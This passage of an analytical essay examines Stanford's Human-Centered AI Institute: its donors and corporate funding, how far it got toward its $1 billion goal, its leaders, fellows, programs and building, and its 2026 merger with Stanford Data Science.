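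Two more council members have HAI posts named for them. Junior professors hold fellowships named for Ram and Vijay Shriram. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who moved from MIT to run HAI's Digital Economy Lab, holds a chair named for Jerry Yang and Akiko Yamazaki. So at least four of the eight investors on the first council, or their families, became donors.

### What companies gave and what they got

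Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and IBM were founding corporate members by 2019–20. That year HAI distributed $2 million in AWS credits to researchers for computing time and began to issue credits from Google. Microsoft later gave some too. The credits were worth between $1.8 million and $3.2 million a year until 2023–24, then fell to $373,050 in 2024–25. If Manyika was right that access to computing would keep researchers from leaving for the big technology companies, HAI was relying on those same companies to provide it. From late 2019, Li and Etchemendy called for another source, a national computing resource for researchers, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024.

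Corporate members also paid for research. In 2021–22 the founding members' program gave faculty and programs almost $1.5 million for work on subjects such as trust in AI and human-robot interaction. A year later industry collaborations had grown to $4.5 million and more than 35 projects, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). HAI's industry funders by then were Accenture, Google, IBM, McKinsey, PepsiCo, the Thai financial group SCBx and Wells Fargo. Some had joined through a corporate affiliate program, which sold companies closer ties to faculty and had a branch for retail and consumer goods.

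HAI printed testimonials in which these companies openly described how they benefited from the program. Wells Fargo's technology chief wrote that it had "helped us tune our new to market offerings". McKinsey valued it as a way to open Silicon Valley to its clients. IBM mentioned joint research and publications, which fit a university's purpose better. Companies join affiliate programs to get something, so none of this is improper, but tuning a bank's products differs from guiding AI by its effects on people.

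HAI reported securing $22 million through its industry programs for 2024–25. That would be about 61 percent of the year's $36.2 million total income, though the $22 million may include commitments for later years. HAI doesn't separate companies from other donors in its accounts, so the actual corporate share is unknown.

### Can an institute guide the people who pay for it?

The comment Anna Lauren Hoffmann shared in 2019, about the people who had created the problems, fits the council better than it fit the launch speakers. Twelve of the 17 members invested in technology companies or came from Google or Microsoft, and they stood to gain or lose from the advice HAI would give. Such donors could influence research without forbidding anything, because researchers who know where next year's grant comes from may choose a different question without anyone outside noticing.

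The founders thought that HAI needed to involve companies in its discussions. Etchemendy told Adams that its biggest role would be to bring universities, companies, governments and civil society together to forecast problems and deal with them. He added that HAI did not claim to have the answers. Companies decide which systems to release, and a university that refuses to deal with them will learn about those decisions late and have little influence on them. This is a good argument for talking to Google but a weaker one for taking its money, because HAI could invite executives to its meetings without asking them to pay for its research.

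Some of HAI's work has been unwelcome to its backers' industry. Its Center for Research on Foundation Models found that the providers of large AI models would not have complied with the European Union's draft AI Act. The Digital Economy Lab studied how advertising funds online misinformation and found that automated ad platforms make the problem worse. Google provides large AI models and runs an automated ad platform. These studies are evidence against the idea that corporate donors control HAI, but they can't show which studies researchers decided not to propose.

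Under a fundraising policy mentioned in Stanford HAI (2022), HAI publishes contributions on its website and updates the list every year. Disclosure lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't remove them. *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI*, a Stanford HAI fundraising brochure, describes an Ethics and Society Review in which a panel from several disciplines assesses every funding proposal for risks to society. This review checks the researchers who ask HAI for grants and was not designed to examine HAI's donors. Landay has also stressed open publication of research, code and data, which makes it harder for a sponsor to suppress a result.

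### How close HAI came to a billion

In May 2026 Stanford HAI said it had given out a total of $60 million in grants. This figure can't be compared with a fundraising target because it doesn't measure money raised. The annual reports are more useful, and the table combines their figures, in millions of dollars.

| Academic year | Total income | Gifts and other income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
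| 2019–20 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 9.8 |
| 2020–21 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 19.8 |
| 2021–22 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 27.3 |
| 2022–23 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 20.8 |
| 2023–24 | 39.1 | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| 2024–25 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 34.5 |
| Total | 264.7 | 223.5 | 143.0 |

Over six years HAI took in about $265 million, including $223.5 million in gifts and other income. The total excludes whatever donors gave for the launch, because the reports on HAI's page *HAI Annual Reports* begin with 2019–20. For most years it also excludes additions to the endowment, where donors' largest gifts often go, and it may exclude unpaid pledges.

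HAI received $4.6 million from endowments in 2024–25, which implies about $92 million invested if the payout rate was 5 percent a year. Together with the gifts, that makes roughly $315 million, less than a third of the goal. If the rest of the $1 billion beyond the gifts were in the endowment, HAI would have received almost $39 million that year, more than eight times what it did. Unless donors have pledged or given very large sums that don't appear in these accounts, HAI was probably far from $1 billion by August 2025. It was not short of money for its own plans, however. According to the same reports, it spent only $143 million of the $265 million.

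HAI no longer advertises the goal. The October 2024 brochure appeals for support in a "moonshot moment" but gives no target. The institute asks on its *Support HAI* page for endowments to attract senior fellows in fields such as robotics, health technology and sustainability.

### New chairs for the council

Hoffman still chaired the council in 2023–24. Li and Hennessy became co-chairs in May 2026, when Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science. Hennessy told Stanford University that the council would offer an "experienced and diverse external perspective" and help "identify and secure the resources" that HAI needs. He has long experience securing resources, having led Stanford for 16 years and launched a fully endowed graduate fellowship program there. The external perspective will have to come from the other members, because both chairs are Stanford professors and Li founded the institute.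 The change also doesn't put much distance between HAI and the industry, since Hennessy has a history with Alphabet and Li has founded an AI company, World Labs.

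## The institute's first structure and what became of it

Stanford put HAI outside its seven schools, alongside the interdisciplinary institutes it already had for subjects such as the environment and economic policy. An institute like this has its own leaders, staff and budget, but relies mostly on professors who belong to university departments. About 200 professors from all seven schools had joined by the time HAI opened. Two years later it had more than 250 affiliated professors from over 90 departments, according to Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022).

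### The first leaders and fellows

Li and Etchemendy led HAI with six associate directors. In their essay for Stanford HAI, they named the fields that each of the three principles would need. Judging by field, two of the associate directors fit each principle, though the founders did not assign them that way.

| Principle | Fields the founders named | Associate directors with related fields |
|---|---|---|
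| Human impact | Humanities and social sciences, economics, education, law, policy, ethics | Susan Athey (economics of technology), Rob Reich (political science) |
| Augmentation | Engineering, medicine, the arts, design | Russ Altman (bioengineering, genetics and medicine), James Landay (computer science) |
| Intelligence | Neuroscience, psychology, cognitive science | Surya Ganguli (applied physics and neurobiology), Christopher Manning (linguistics and computer science) |

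This range followed from the founders' argument that effects on people should guide AI. Somebody had to study those effects, and computer scientists have no special training in wages, courts or elections. HAI gave economists the same rank as computer scientists, rather than just asking them for advice as a computer science department could have done.

The first six included nobody from law, education or the arts, although the founders had named all three fields. Daniel Ho, from law, and Michele Elam, from literature, joined that December. In November 2023, Stanford HAI (2023) announced three-year terms for Julian Nyarko, a law professor; Ge Wang, who writes music software and founded the Stanford Laptop Orchestra; and Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies. Elam, Ho and Reich became senior fellows. Athey had left in July 2022 to become chief economist of the US Justice Department's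 antitrust division, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

Two later programs tried to change how engineers work, which a varied leadership does not do by itself. In 2020 HAI, the computer science department and Stanford's ethics center started Embedded EthiCS, whose fellows write ethics material for computer science courses. The Ethics and Society Review of grant proposals required researchers to suggest ways to reduce their projects' risks. In a survey, 58 percent of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). That figure may be too high, because the researchers were judging their own work. Still, this is close to the influence of the humanities on technology that Li had asked for in her driveway.

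HAI also named 19 distinguished fellows, an honorary title for which Adams mentions no duties. They included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect; and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Most of the 19 were computer scientists, but the list also included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum. Seven fellows worked for Google, DeepMind, Microsoft or McKinsey, and three of them also sat on the advisory council.

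Russell was already warning that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Bengio and Hinton later gave the same warning. The fellows' views on this question therefore ranged more widely than those in HAI's founding texts. There is little sign that the fellows as a group shaped HAI's program. The exception is Erik Brynjolfsson, who moved to Stanford and built a research center there.

### The first projects and programs

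The founders set four goals: research across disciplines, a worldwide community around human-centered AI, education for professionals and future AI workers, and policy forums that would lead to action. They called the policy forums the most important, but HAI's early spending doesn't reflect that. In 2019–20 it spent 25 percent of its money on research programs, 2 percent on policy programs and the dissemination of research, and 1 percent on educational programs, according to Stanford HAI. Some of the 28 percent that went to events, partnerships and communications probably served policy as well.

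HAI began funding research before its launch. Li and Etchemendy counted roughly 50 funded projects in their essay, Adams counted roughly 55 teams, and a Stanford HAI article six days after the launch again gave the figure as 50. The early grants were small. HAI awarded $1.2 million in seed grants in 2018, or about $48,000 each if the money paid for the 25 projects it had announced that October.

One of the launch projects used an algorithm to assign refugees to places where they were likely to integrate well. In 2022, HAI funded more work on the subject through a Hoffman-Yee grant, this time for matching tools that both immigrants and governments could use. This is an improvement in human-centered terms, because consulting the tool gives refugees a choice they don't have when an algorithm assigns them a place.

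Another team built prototypes of AI systems for intensive care units. In August 2019, Li described a related use to congressional staff, in which sensors could detect hospital workers who were not meeting hygiene standards and remind them to wash their hands. The reminders would help staff and protect patients, but the same sensors would let a hospital monitor its employees. Whether this counts as augmentation depends on what the hospital does with the records. A separate project studied how self-driving vehicles would affect infrastructure and governance.

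HAI says about $12 million in seed grants since 2018 has drawn more than $25 million in outside funding. The recipients would presumably have raised some of that money without the grants.

HAI started the fellowships on time and ran them with Stanford's ethics center, its journalism fellowship program and its Center for International Security and Cooperation. The first group, in 2019–20, included the ethics fellow Kate Vredenburgh, the journalist Garance Burke and the security fellow Shazeeda Ahmed. Stephanie Dinkins, the first artist in residence, had made an interactive AI memoir in the form of a sculpture.

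Executive education took longer. The founders had promised a program with the business school for the summer of 2019, but HAI's first executive class didn't open until January 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the delay, but not the missed start in summer 2019. In 2021–22, 5,000 executives and professionals enrolled.

Adams also lists five partner organizations. Besides AI4ALL, they were:

- the AI Index, a yearly collection of data about the field
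- AI100, a hundred-year study that publishes a report every five years
- the Center for the Study of Language and Information at Stanford
- the Center for AI Safety

The last of these was a Stanford center, which HAI's first annual report lists among the institute's centers and labs as the "Center on AI Safety". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is a different and later organization.

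### At least 20 new professors

HAI needed the help of other departments to make its planned hires, which were to include ten junior fellows. Stanford HAI's *Apply Now to Become a HAI Fellow* describes a junior fellow as a research assistant professor who belongs to both HAI and a traditional department such as psychology. A 2020 advertisement, reposted in the International Society for Presence Research's *Job* (2020), offered generous research support and a teaching load of one course a year. The appointment lasted five years and was not renewable.

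The arrangement gives a new professor colleagues and students in an established field. It also works against one of HAI's aims, to support people at "intersections often overlooked by traditional academic departments". They need a place in one of those departments to be hired, and after five years they will probably have to persuade another department to offer them a permanent position.

By July 2023 HAI had hired three junior fellows: Johannes Eichstaedt, a psychologist who analyzes social media posts for signs of mental health; Hariharan Subramonyam, who studies how teams design AI; and Shriti Raj. To keep ten five-year posts filled, the institute would have had to hire two people a year. The senior professors who arrived included Brynjolfsson in 2020 and Yejin Choi, who works on language and AI, in 2025.

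That makes at least five hires. When HAI described its achievements in 2026, it said it had "hired junior and senior faculty" but gave no number. No public count shows whether it reached 20. HAI had 22 senior fellows by February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but that total doesn't show how many were new hires because the title also goes to professors Stanford already employed, such as Elam, Ho and Reich.

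### The shared building

According to Adams, HAI and a new data science institute were to "anchor" a 200,000-square-foot building. Stanford built one that resembles this plan, but without HAI as a named occupant.

In December 2020 the university's trustees approved the concept and site for a "Bridge Complex for the Digital Future", to replace a former biology building at the corner of Jane Stanford Way and Lomita Mall. Stanford University's *Stanford trustees express gratitude for campus pandemic response* says the complex would house programs in statistics, computer science, symbolic systems and related fields. The Computing and Data Science building (CoDa) opened on that corner in January 2025. It has 167,000 square feet, about a sixth less than the 2019 figure. Stanford University's *CoDa marks new era for computing and data science at Stanford* (2025) says the computer science and statistics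 departments share the building with Stanford Data Science.

CoDa appears to be the building Stanford promised HAI, though Stanford has not said so outright. It houses Stanford Data Science, and the timing fits, since architects began work in 2019, according to The Stanford Daily's *Computing and Data Science building opens its doors* (2025). No one has publicly explained why HAI dropped out. HAI had meanwhile moved from Cordura Hall to the ground floor of the Gates Computer Science Building, which Stanford remodeled during the pandemic. Li and Etchemendy called this HAI's "first home". The 2026 merger gave HAI a place in CoDa through Stanford Data Science.

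### The congressional boot camp

The founders announced their "first Congressional Bootcamp" for the summer of 2019, with Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Congressional staff came to Stanford in late August 2019 for a three-day Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp, which HAI sponsored with the Hoover Institution and Freeman Spogli's Cyber Policy Center. However, HAI's list of milestones dates the launch of the congressional program to 2022.

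The event was only partly HAI's. VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI* traces the series to a cybersecurity boot camp in 2014, and the 2019 edition was the fourth. Cyber policy experts Herb Lin and Andrew Grotto led it. Staffers had to decide whether a fictional hospital should pay a ransom to hackers, and in a lab session they tried to break into webcams. AI had its own session and was the topic of the keynote dinner. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019), Etchemendy said at the dinner that his greatest worry was inequality. He feared that less of the economy's income would go to workers and more to "the machine owners".

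HAI has given both 2019 and 2022 as the boot camp's starting date. Stanford HAI (2023) wrote that it had launched the boot camp in 2019 with 24 attendees and that 76 staffers had taken part in all, 28 of them that August. That leaves 48 from earlier years, about twice the size of the 2022 class, so the total must include 2019. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024), which relies on travel disclosures filed with Congress, starts its count in 2022. HAI probably kept its promise in 2019 by joining an existing program, then started its own program, devoted to AI, three years later. It held the latest boot camp in August 2026.

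### A global hub

The founders wanted HAI to become a "global hub" for people who build, study, use or regulate AI. They set no measure for this, so nobody can say exactly when HAI would have met the goal. The best evidence of success is probably the AI Index, because people elsewhere choose to use it. Readers downloaded the 2024 edition 135,000 times, and HAI says the governments of the United States, China and the United Kingdom have referred to the Index. But the Index began in 2017, before HAI did, so HAI inherited some of this reach.

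HAI has also worked with institutions abroad. In May 2021 it held a policy course with the Brookings Institution and the European University Institute for 28 current and former senior policymakers. In January 2026 it signed a memorandum with the Swiss National AI Institute, which is led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. The two institutes plan to develop open models and ways of testing them, and to exchange researchers. But the memorandum commits them only to "explore" joint projects, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and it is too early to judge the results.

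A hub can also mean that everyone comes to California, a problem Landay seems aware of. He told Stanford University that human-centered AI must be shaped with diverse communities and that HAI should not be "exporting a Silicon Valley worldview". He mentioned universities in Asia, the Middle East and Europe as partners or possible partners.

### The reorganization of 2026

HAI had been changing for some time before Stanford merged it with Stanford Data Science on May 4, 2026. Landay had become a third co-director by 2023–24, and the Stanford AI Lab, which Li once directed, "joined forces" with HAI in 2025. Landay was still co-director in January 2026, but Stanford HAI's May announcement describes him as "continuing" as director, so he must have become sole director before the merger.

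Li is now special advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, a role that covers research, partnerships, education and student careers across the university. She remains a senior fellow at HAI and has the title of founding director. Etchemendy also remains a senior fellow and advisor. Emmanuel Candès, the mathematician who founded Stanford Data Science, became an associate director of HAI, responsible for computing resources.

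These changes ended HAI's original partnership between a computer scientist and a philosopher. The director and both chairs of the advisory council are now professors of computer science. Landay's field is about people as much as machines, and scholars from other disciplines still hold less senior posts. But HAI was founded on the complaint that computer scientists had too much say over AI, and its top leadership is now less of a safeguard against that than it was in 2019.

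Landay attributed the reorganization to the pace of change. The founders had bet that AI would have profound effects on society, he said, but "what we didn't know then is how fast AI would transform life". He thinks there is now much less time to shape the technology for the public good. The founders were right that AI's effects would be profound, but the institute had promised to forecast those effects, and Landay frankly admitted that the founders had misjudged how quickly they would come.

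Speed explains why Stanford wanted to act, but Landay's other reason better explains why it chose a merger. Work on health care, astronomy or education increasingly needs large, often sensitive collections of data and the computing power to use them. Stanford Data Science brought expertise in such data and Marlowe, a cluster of the specialized chips researchers use to train AI models. Landay wants teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers and designers, instead of the usual lab of about five. HAI's first grants of around $48,000 could not have paid for teams of that size.

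Landay also made openness the institute's defining commitment, covering research, code, data, models and courses. The 2019 essay contains no such commitment. He argues that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe or harmful without knowing what is in it, and that open publication separates universities from the leading AI companies. Openness lets outsiders check a model, and it suits a university that cannot outspend those companies. But it is not enough to establish safety, because researchers with full access to a model still cannot explain much of its behavior. A university also cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, a risk that neither of Stanford's texts on the merger discusses.

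Seven years after the launch, Landay is still working out what "human-centered AI" should mean in practice. He wants researchers to consider a project's effects on users, communities and society from conception through deployment and maintenance. This would extend the kind of scrutiny the Ethics and Society Review provides into the years after a project is funded.
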